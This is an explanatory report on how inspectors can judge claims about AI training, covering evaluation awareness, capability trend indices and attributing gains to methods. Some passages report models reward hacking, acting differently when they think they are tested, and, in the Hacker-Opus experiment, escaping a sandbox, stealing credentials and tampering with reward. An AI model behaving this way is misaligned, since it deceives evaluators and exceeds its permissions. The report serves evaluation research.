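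Other evidence on how much awareness changes behaviour is mixed. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Anthropic likewise saw only modest effects in Claude Opus 4.8.

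Developers can try to measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by suppressing the model's internal signals of being tested. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with some harmful requests, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic could not tell whether its tests had made the model look safer than it was, or whether suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises misuse.

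For a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested affected a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company did not report whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot correct the audit's results for the effect of this awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

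### Anthropic's model trained on exploitable tasks

In an August 2026 experiment, Anthropic deliberately gave a model a bad training history and then tested whether audits would reveal it. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained Hacker-Opus, a model the size of Claude Opus, with large-scale RL on 80 real training environments that they knew it could exploit. They wanted to approximate a training run by a developer that had made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

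Hacker-Opus learned to cheat in training, and its misbehaviour then spread to other situations. In simulated security tests, it escaped its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get the answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. Its chain of thought expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score.

The same model appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader and no way to earn a high reward by misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the task. They concluded that misalignment in such a model is very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural audits. A broad audit could therefore pass a model like this because few of the audit's scenarios include anything to exploit.

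The remedy is to add scenarios with a visible grader and an opportunity to cheat. After its released models attacked real systems during security evaluations, Anthropic added similar tests aimed at that behaviour, including a security exercise that has no solution within the permitted targets. Anthropic says its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

Such a test can reveal misbehaviour but not its origin. An inspector who saw Hacker-Opus attack a server would not know whether it had learned to do so from exploitable RL environments, its pretraining data or another model's outputs. Qi and colleagues had better evidence because they also tested the checkpoint they started from. It never carried out an unauthorised attack, so something in the later training was responsible. Comparing the two checkpoints does not show whether the cause was the exploitable environments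 or additional RL in general. Finding out would take a control run on repaired environments. The researchers call reward hacking a plausible risk factor for the real incidents, and describe this conclusion as tentative.

### Where behaviour is good evidence

Behaviour is much more informative when it is likely under one training history and very unlikely under the others. For example, a forbidden dataset might contain unpublished laboratory measurements. Suppose a model trained on it has a 40% chance of stating a set of these values correctly, while any other model has a 1% chance, since the values could have leaked or reached it some other way. An inspector who starts with a 30% suspicion that the model trained on the data would be about 94% sure after correct answers. Wrong answers would lower the suspicion only to 21%, because many models trained on the data would not remember the values.

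The inspector has to choose facts that nobody could work out from public sources, such as a long list of arbitrary measurements. As with planted strings, someone must also check whether copies of the data exist elsewhere.

When an inspector gives two checkpoints of a model the same test with the same prompts and tools, many of the test's flaws affect both scores alike, so a clear change in score points to the training between them. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), published on OpenAI's alignment blog, reports that models' reasoning about grading and oversight increased during part of the RL that OpenAI used to improve the abilities of o3 and newer models. The increase appeared in tests of ability, tests of alignment and games.

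However, a model's awareness of being tested can change between checkpoints. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. If misbehaviour falls over the same period, the model may have become better behaved or better at spotting tests. Inspectors can reduce this problem by comparing the checkpoints on tasks that closely resemble real use. A stable score, such as the monitorability score in OpenAI's grading incident, is also ambiguous because two opposing effects may have cancelled out.

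### Which claims need access to the training process

| Claim about training | What behaviour can show | What the inspector needs to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The model never trained on a certain dataset | Recall of facts found only there is strong evidence against the claim | The data records, and re-execution to check them |
| The developer removed a dangerous ability | Recovering the ability with very little fine-tuning is strong evidence against the claim | Permission to fine-tune the model, with good demonstrations |
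| A certain stage of training changed the model's conduct | A difference between checkpoints supports the claim | Both checkpoints, and a control run to identify the ingredient responsible |
| No grader read the chain of thought | Little, because an unchanged model could still have had such a grader | The grader's code and the inputs it received |
| The RL tasks did not reward cheating | Cheating in front of a grader is a reason to investigate | The tasks, the attempts and their scores |
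| The run stayed below a computation cap | Almost nothing, because better methods can produce the same ability with less computation | Verified training records and accounts of chip use |

Rules about a model's behaviour, such as the Chinese refusal requirement, are easier to test, but the prompts should resemble ordinary use closely enough that the model does not respond as it would to a test.

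## Measuring whether a model improved more than expected

Suspicion of restricted training often starts with a surprisingly high score. Before looking for a cause, an inspector has to establish that the model improved by more than the earlier trend predicts, and that the excess is larger than the measurement error.

A single test is rarely enough to tell whether a model improved more than expected. Weak and strong models alike score 0% on a test that is too hard and close to 100% on one that is too easy. Models often reach the top score on a new test within a year, which leaves too few useful scores to show a long-run trend.

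### Putting many tests on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of many tests into one scale of ability. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each model has an ability C, each test has a difficulty D on the same scale, and the predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α is high when the questions are all about equally hard. On a test with difficulty D = 2 and α = 3, a model with ability 1.5 should score 18%, one with ability 2.5 should score 82%, and one with ability 4 should score 99.8%.

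Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so a computer estimates them together. It starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests, because those models' scores link the tests' difficulties.

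The scale is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would not change the predictions. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one easy test, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models available improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

The index agrees fairly well with a quite different measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. A model's time horizon, as METR defines it, is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Ability on the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

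But one number cannot describe every skill. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Claude models would therefore get a higher rating from a set of tests that included more programming. Even splitting one programming test into two would give programming more weight, because the method works with whole tests rather than single questions.

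The index is also imprecise for models near the top of the available tests. On the test with D = 2 and α = 3, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to about nine days of progress at the usual rate. A rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to about five months, and a handful of badly written questions could easily cause or hide a one-point difference. Hardly any models do well on new, very hard tests, and Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of these tests for that reason.

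### How far a model is from the trend

To find out what to expect from a new model, an analyst plots the abilities of earlier models against their release dates and fits a straight line. The new model's distance from that line is its residual:

residual = measured ability − (a + b × release date)

Here a is the line's starting level and b is its slope. Dividing the residual by b gives how many years ahead of the trend the model is.

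Earlier models also scatter around the line, so the analyst compares the new model's residual with the usual size of that scatter, s. The line is also uncertain when it depends on only a few models. With eight earlier models at equal intervals and the new one next in the series, the standard 95% range for an ordinary model is about 3.1 × s on either side of the line. With a very large number of earlier models, it would be about 2 × s.

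### The jump Anthropic measured for Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced the company's own version of the index. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of tests, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few models and tests link the internal and public scores, so Anthropic warns against comparing its figures with Epoch AI's.

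Anthropic wanted to know whether its models had started to improve faster. It took the best-scoring configuration of each Claude model, left out any model that did not beat all its predecessors, and split the remaining series in two at a breakpoint. It then fitted a line to each part and divided the later slope by the earlier one. This slope ratio would be 1 if the rate of improvement had not changed. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

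*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of the card, lists the slopes behind the lowest and highest ratios:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slope is almost the same in both rows. The later slope differs because it depends on very few models, and with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6 it is essentially the slope between that model and Mythos Preview. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the gap between the two looks like about 8 points on Anthropic's chart, and they were announced two months apart. That is a rate of 48 points a year, about three times the earlier rate. (The gap was probably closer to 11 points, given the official figure of 67.4 points a year.) If Anthropic had announced the same model two months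 later, the rate would have been 24 points a year, or 1.5 times the earlier rate. A company's choice of launch date can therefore change the slope ratio as much as the model's ability can.

The residual is less sensitive to the date. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, Anthropic fitted a line through its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead (5.8 ÷ 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years). A two-month delay would have reduced that lead to about three months. Opus 4.7 was only about 1.0 point above the line, which Anthropic considered within normal error.

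By the 3.1 × s rule, 5.8 points is outside the normal range if earlier models typically fell within about 1.9 points of the line. Anthropic says the historical trend is steady enough that a meaningful departure should be detectable. It concluded that Mythos Preview appeared to be above the trend, but that the error bars were "quite large", partly because most of the company's tests were too easy for the model.

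Anthropic calculates those error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the tests. The ranges are wide even for later models. Claude Opus 5 scores 162.1, with a range from 158.0 to 167.3, and Claude Mythos 5 scores 161.3, with a range from 157.3 to 165.4.

These ranges may still understate how much the choice of tests matters, because two random selections of 80% share most of their tests. For a simple average, scores from such selections vary only half as much as scores from entirely new test sets of the original size. But a set of tests that suits Claude models in general would raise the whole trend line along with the new model's score, and that part of the error would cancel out.

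Anthropic says it is most uncertain about the choice of tests, since another reasonable choice could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It removed groups of tests and models to confirm that the slope ratio was relatively stable. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had at first looked like a break in the trend. This could happen if the index overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because the first model to do well on them would then score too high. The system card doesn't give the result of this second check.

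### What outsiders objected to

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the most serious objection, that Anthropic may optimise its models more for its internal tests than for public ones, which would inflate their internal scores compared with Epoch AI's. The writer Ramez Naam tried converting the internal scores to Epoch AI's public scale, which made the jump look less impressive. But he had a Claude model do the conversion, and at least one point on his graph doesn't match the public figure. The paper accepts that progress in Anthropic's models sped up on Anthropic's own scale, but considers Mythos Preview a likely outlier.

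Outsiders can't easily repeat the fit, because Anthropic published the scores only as a chart. For *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant read the values off the image and found a mistake in the original scale. Anthropic meant to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points, but used a later model with the same name. It corrected this in the Opus 4.7 card. The correction may partly explain why the reported trend fell from more than 15 points a year to 13.6. It should not affect the slope ratio much, since stretching the scale changes both slopes in the same proportion.

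The consultant also used the scores to predict METR's results, which could have provided an independent check. The predicted time horizon for Mythos Preview was about 40 hours. METR could not confirm or refute this because its longest task takes people 30 hours and very few take more than 16. Predictions of the time horizon at an 80% success rate are easier to check. For Mythos Preview, that prediction was 5.5 hours.

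The slope ratio also does not reflect later models that fall back to the trend. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 left the ratio unchanged because the calculation ignored it for being less capable than Mythos Preview. The same was true of Opus 4.7. Both models were close to the old trend, which is evidence against a lasting acceleration, yet neither could lower the ratio. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a blog post, interprets the return to the trend as a sign that Mythos Preview was ahead because of its larger size. The post also suggests that Anthropic probably evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay than usual, which would affect the model's position on the time axis.

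Even a real bend in the trend would not show what caused it. Anthropic attributes the gain to human research, but that claim needs separate evidence.

### Explanations to exclude before crediting training

A model's score can change even when its weights don't, for example because of a change in the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages what it can remember during a task. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day, on a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The lower score came from the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and the higher score came from a harness that includes context-management features OpenAI designed. If someone compared the 99.9% with an older model's score on the standard harness, about 37 points of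 the apparent gain would come from the change in harness.

A fault in the harness can have a similar effect. Anthropic found that its software had limited some models to a context of 200,000 tokens when they could handle a million. It retested Opus 4.6 without the limit before comparing it with Mythos Preview. Correcting the fault only for the new model might have overstated the improvement. Evaluators can avoid this problem by rerunning the old model whenever the harness changes.

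When a model cheats on a test, its score depends on how the evaluator counts the cheating. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview had to speed up a program, and it moved the work outside the part that the test timed. In another, it found the grader's test data and trained a forecasting model on it. Anthropic excluded these runs from the results. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed honestly, 20 succeed by cheating and 30 fail. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if the evaluator leaves out the attempts that cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success. A trend across models is therefore meaningful only if every model was scored by the same rule. In June 2026, METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under different scoring rules, and did not consider the figures robust.

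Replacing the grader can also shift scores. When Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.6 as the grader of answers to harmful requests, the new grader detected moderate violations that the old one might have rated harmless. Anthropic warned that earlier models' scores might differ from those it had published.

A model may also do better because it uses more computation for each answer. It can reason for longer, make more attempts or continue past the point where it would have stopped. ExploitBench, a security test, awards up to 16 points for progress towards a working attack on a browser component. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged 9.62 points without intervention and 10.14 when the test software prompted it to continue after it stopped early. The gain was small in this case, but it required no additional training.

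Repeated attempts can produce an apparent improvement by chance. Anthropic describes a case in which Mythos Preview was optimising a program and ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, seeking a lucky measurement. It recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as its new best, although the typical time was about 7.58. An evaluator who reports the best of many attempts for a new model but a single attempt for an old one makes the same mistake. To avoid this, evaluators can compare models at several fixed budgets and plot score against cost.

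Leaked questions raise scores without a matching rise in ability. If a model can answer 60% of a test's questions by itself and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them, it will score 68% (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60). In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of programming ability, in part because leading models had seen some of its problems in training (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). Ho and colleagues used this test in their index. Evaluators can check for leaks by looking for canary strings, or by writing new questions of the same difficulty and seeing whether the score falls.

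Keeping the questions secret does not stop a developer from training on the same kind of task. A model trained on thousands of multiple-choice science questions may do better on a science test because it has learned the format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from cheating, since developers have good reasons to train on useful tasks. They argue that one family of models may look better than another only because it had more of this training. They propose fine-tuning every model on the same relevant examples before the test. If the new model's lead then disappears, the earlier training on the task was probably responsible. This fine-tuning is meant to make the comparison fair, not to find one model's full ability.

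Ho and colleagues looked for a related effect across the industry by fitting the index separately to tests on which large developers had published results and tests on which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. Random divisions of the tests often produced gaps of a similar size, with an average p-value of 0.22, so the difference could be due to chance. It is also an average over many models, so one developer could have gained far more from such practice than the others.

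### How often an ordinary release would raise the alarm

Ho and colleagues tested their method of detecting accelerations on artificial data. They simulated models and tests over several years, added noise, and recorded an acceleration whenever the slope ratio passed a threshold. With moderate noise, the method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all the models sped up. When they simulated steady progress, the method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. This rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period observed.

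A false-alarm rate of 38% makes a single alarm weak evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pace has really doubled, and the method would notice this 90% of the time. After an alarm, the probability of a real doubling is only

0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.38) ≈ 0.21

When the researchers applied the method to real data, they found a break in April 2024, when the rate of improvement rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This was just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. They recommend using the method alongside other evidence to decide what to investigate further.

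The simulations don't give the false-alarm rate for Anthropic's version, which has far fewer models on its trend line. A simple calculation gives a rough idea. Assume that the true trend is 13.6 points a year, that an ordinary new model lies exactly on it, and that each score has an independent random error. The table shows how often the slope between two successive models would look at least twice as steep as the trend:

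| Time between releases | Expected gain | Chance of a false doubling with a typical error of 1 point | With a typical error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 points | 21% | 34% |
| 2 months | 2.3 points | 5% | 21% |
| 4 months | 4.5 points | Less than 0.1% | 5% |
| 6 months | 6.8 points | Less than 0.1% | 0.8% |

The ranges for Opus 5 and Mythos 5 correspond to errors of slightly more than 2 points, although errors that affect all Claude models alike would cancel out. With an error of 2 points and releases two months apart, about one ordinary release in five would look like a doubling. Leaving out models that fail to set a record raises this share to about 27%, because it removes new models with unluckily low scores. Trying three breakpoints and reporting the highest ratio would raise the share further. Any one pair of models would have about a 0.4% chance of showing a ratio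 as high as 4.28.

A monitor can reduce false alarms by requiring a larger gap between releases or a higher threshold, but it then takes longer to notice a real change. It should also fix the tests, the breakpoint and the threshold before seeing the new model's scores. Even with a 5% false-alarm rate per release, ten ordinary releases would have a 40% chance of producing at least one alarm.

If a random error in one measurement had caused the Mythos Preview result, its successors should have returned to the old trend. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were on that trend, but they were not larger successors to Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 was again above it, as was Opus 5, the first Opus model to exceed it. Anthropic does not interpret Opus 5 as a further acceleration and calls the picture inconclusive. The repeated results make a random error a less likely explanation, but Anthropic scored all of the models largely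 on its own tests, so the results could still reflect a selection of tests that favours its newer models.

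## Tracing an improvement to a training method

Suppose a new model is clearly above the trend. Since the previous model, the developer has enlarged the pretraining run, added more RL and trained on outputs from another company's models. Any of these changes could explain the improvement. To attribute the improvement to one of them, an inspector has to work out how good the model would have been without it.

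### The comparison behind a causal claim

The effect of a training method is the difference between two scores:

effect = score of the model as trained − score of the same model trained without the method

The model trained with the method already exists, but the model trained without it has to come from a counterfactual run, and someone has to decide what "without the method" means. If an inspector removes a forbidden dataset, the developer can either train on less text or replace the dataset with permitted text. For a ban, replacement is usually the right choice, because a developer that obeyed the rule would have trained on something else. The same reasoning applies to reward signals. If a rule forbids graders from reading the chain of thought, the right comparison is a run whose graders cannot read it, rather than a run without RL. OpenAI did such a run when it repeated the training for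 GPT-5.4 Instant.

Comparing one run that uses the method with one that doesn't is rarely enough, because changing the random seed also changes the score. Suppose scores from identical runs with different seeds have a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points, so an effect smaller than twice that, about 2.8 points, could easily be luck. With n runs on each side, the standard deviation of the difference is √(2/n), so four runs on each side would lower the threshold to about 1.4 points and eight would lower it to 1 point. Nobody repeats a frontier training run eight times, so the estimate of seed noise normally has to come from smaller models.

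### Sharing the credit between methods

The gain from one training method can also depend on which others are used. For example, a model might score 50 on a mathematics test with neither distillation nor RL, 68 with distillation alone, 67 with RL alone and 70 with both. Removing distillation from the combination lowers the score by only 3 points, and removing RL lowers it by only 2, although together they added 20. A developer accused of distillation could therefore truthfully report that its model would have scored nearly as well without it.

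The credit each method gets therefore depends on the order in which the methods are counted. Distillation gets 18 points if it is counted first and 3 if it is counted last. Averaging over both orders gives distillation 10.5 points and RL 9.5. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It divides the total fairly, but with ten methods it would take 1,024 different runs. An inspector can get most of the benefit by asking for only the few combinations that matter, especially a run without any method that could replace the suspected one.

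Removing methods one at a time can also give them too much credit. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced four modern components of a small language model with older versions. Multiplying the separate results suggested that the four components together cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 3.55, but replacing all four at once gave a factor of only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might work far worse than it did in a Model T.

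### Compute-equivalent gain

A three-point gain on a mathematics test may represent a very different amount of progress from a three-point gain on a programming test. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed converting both gains into training compute. A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the method.

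Suppose ten times the compute adds 5 points and the method adds 3. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the method is worth

10^(3/5) = 10^0.6 ≈ 4

times the compute. Davidson and colleagues applied this to a method that trains a checking model on human ratings of each step in a solution. About 200 times the compute had raised the score by 20 points, and the method raised it by 8, so its gain was 200^(8/20), or about 8.

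In a review of published results, with no new experiments, most of the methods studied improved models as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. The training these methods required usually took less than 1% as much compute as pretraining.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | The two models came from different families, and the larger one's compute is a guess |
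| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests, more than 67 on mathematics tests | 10% | One way of calculating it gives 1,700 on a mathematics test, which seems implausible |
| Fine-tuning on instructions, then RL from human preferences | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | The training directly optimised the score in question |

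Distillation, in the first row, shows why a cap on FLOP needs separate rules about data. If distillation improves results as much as ten times the compute, a developer could use it to train a model with 10²³ FLOP that matches a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP on those tests.

A large compute-equivalent gain can also mean that extra compute did little to improve the baseline models. Davidson and colleagues first estimated that asking a model to reason step by step was worth more than nine times the compute on many tests. That estimate used Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size. With another family of models, the gain was equivalent to between 1.2 and 2 times the compute on seven tests. On an eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation was meaningless. An inspector should therefore ask for the scores behind a compute-equivalent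 gain and the sizes of the baseline models.

### Why small runs can mislead

Most comparisons use small models to save compute, rather than repeating the full-scale run without the method. This works only if the method improves small and large models by about the same amount.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from some of the most important methods depend on the scale of training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain, even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested.

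They then trained two kinds of network at several sizes: the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use, and the older LSTM. The part of the loss that training can remove fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is the compute. Because the exponents differ, the Transformer's advantage almost doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extrapolated that switching from the LSTM to an early form of the Transformer gave a 352-fold gain in compute efficiency at a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. This switch and a better balance between model size and data together account for 88% of the total gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

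The extrapolation is long because the largest model had 29 million weights. Changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter moves the estimated total gain from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also looked for changes in the exponents and found that they contributed little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the newer result but suggests another reason for it, which is that developers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building ever larger models.

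An inspector should repeat a comparison at three or more sizes to see whether the gap widens, because a single small run could make an important method look minor. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that some methods could even harm small models but help large ones. They did not study RL, so their findings about scale may not apply to it.

The measured gain from a method also depends on the reference model. In the same study, mixture-of-experts models improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs as compute grows, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2. An agreement that limits gains from a method would therefore have to name the reference model in advance.

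### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

RL raises scores on mathematics and programming tests, often by a lot. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at using what it learned in pretraining. The answer affects how much of a model's improvement should be attributed to a restricted RL stage.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem each time, then

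pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

On a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model, which has had no RL, solves each problem 2% of the time. After RL, the model solves one 60% of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, RL raises the average score from 2% to 30%. If the models get 256 attempts per problem and need only one success, the base model scores 99% and the RL model 50%.

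Yue and colleagues saw the same kind of crossover in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models before and after RL in which a program checked the final answers. The RL models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead of its RL version at 128 attempts. By contrast, distillation from a stronger model extended the range of problems a model could solve.

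A model given many attempts is also more likely to reach a correct answer by luck. To check for this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model and the RL model each solved 25 of these problems. The base model used sound reasoning at least once on 24 of them, and the RL model did so on 23. Programming tasks showed a similar crossover, and a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

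Several replies dispute how far this result extends. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, a study that argues that longer RL can make a model solve problems that its base model fails even after extensive sampling. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to pretraining checkpoints and raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to the same questions, RL only made it more reliable. They suspect that the model had already learned from fine-tuning what it would otherwise have learned from RL.

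That explanation does not fully account for the results of Yue and colleagues, who also applied RL directly to pretrained models in their mathematics experiments. And 32 attempts may be too few to reach the crossover. But Qwen2.5 may be an unusual starting point. *Select and Improve* (2026) cites evidence that the Qwen2.5 base models already reason well without special prompts, which suggests that pretraining had prepared them for such problems.

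Experiments with known pretraining data can better separate the effects of pretraining from those of RL. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who varied the mixture of pretraining data and then applied RL. The RL mostly strengthened patterns learned in pretraining, so different mixtures led to different behaviour after RL. In another controlled study, which *Select and Improve* cites, a model had learned several ways to solve a problem, and RL made it settle on the most accurate one.

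The evidence therefore suggests that short RL runs on mathematics mainly bring out existing abilities. It is much less informative about the largest current runs, which train models on long tasks with tools. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods of the time and think more RL, or training over many rounds of interaction, might take models beyond their existing abilities.

Even if RL only improves reliability, that improvement can make a model useful or dangerous. If a task has 20 steps and RL raises the chance of completing each from 50% to 90%, the chance of finishing the task rises from about one in a million to 12%. A regulator concerned with what a model can do in practice should credit RL with that change, although pretraining still deserves credit for making it possible.

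### Gains from random rewards

If RL mostly brings out existing abilities, the reward may not need to contain much information. Shao and colleagues tested an extreme case in 2025 by rewarding a model at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that this raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, by 21.4 points on the MATH-500 test, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little with random rewards or got worse.

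Wu and colleagues suspected that the Qwen model had seen the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), they gave it the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, and it completed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new dataset that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards may therefore have helped the Qwen model recall answers it had memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for such a mechanism inside the model's layers.

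Shao and colleagues offered a different explanation. RL programs commonly limit, or clip, how far one update can change the probability of a token. With random rewards, clipping could favour whatever the model already tended to do, and Qwen models tend to reason by writing code, which works well on mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains, and reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. It also notes that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to the format of the prompt. A poorly suited prompt lowers a model's starting score, so part of an apparent gain may come from learning the format.

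*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that the starting checkpoint also matters, since two checkpoints trained on identical attempts with identical random rewards changed by different amounts. The paper proposes using random rewards deliberately to find out how much ability further training can bring out of a model without telling it which answers are right.

The studies differ in models, prompts and clipping, so the cause remains unsettled. The choice of control still matters, because training with correct rewards scored 29.1 points higher than no RL but only 7.7 points higher than training with random rewards. An inspector who wants to know what a forbidden reward signal taught a model should ask for a comparison run with the same problems and number of updates but a permitted or random reward, and should use a test newer than the model.

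### How referees questioned DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek credited R1's reasoning ability mainly to RL with rewards for correct answers. OpenAI had alleged that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which could instead explain that ability. Referees raised this question in the peer review file that *Nature* published with the R1 paper in September 2025.

DeepSeek replied that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs. It acknowledged that the web pages used to pretrain the base model included text written by OpenAI's models, so the base model could have learned from those models indirectly. The company also applied RL to a mathematics model that Alibaba released before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. The Alibaba model improved substantially too, and it could not have learned to reason from o1's answers in pretraining.

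This control shows that RL can produce a large gain without outputs from o1, but not how much of R1's gain came from RL, because R1 started from a different base model trained on later data. Outputs from earlier OpenAI models may also have had an influence. Testing a second family of models would have made the control more convincing, given how strongly a later Alibaba mathematics model responded to random rewards.

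DeepSeek would have had to remove the copied text and pretrain the base model again to measure the text's effect directly. Referees can ask for explanations and modest experiments, but they cannot reasonably ask a company to repeat pretraining. They also rely on the company's description of its data, which an auditor could check against the records.

### Removing data and estimating its influence

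In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did run such an experiment for another kind of data. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about the subject and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. Because the researchers controlled the rest of the training, they could attribute the difference to the filtering.

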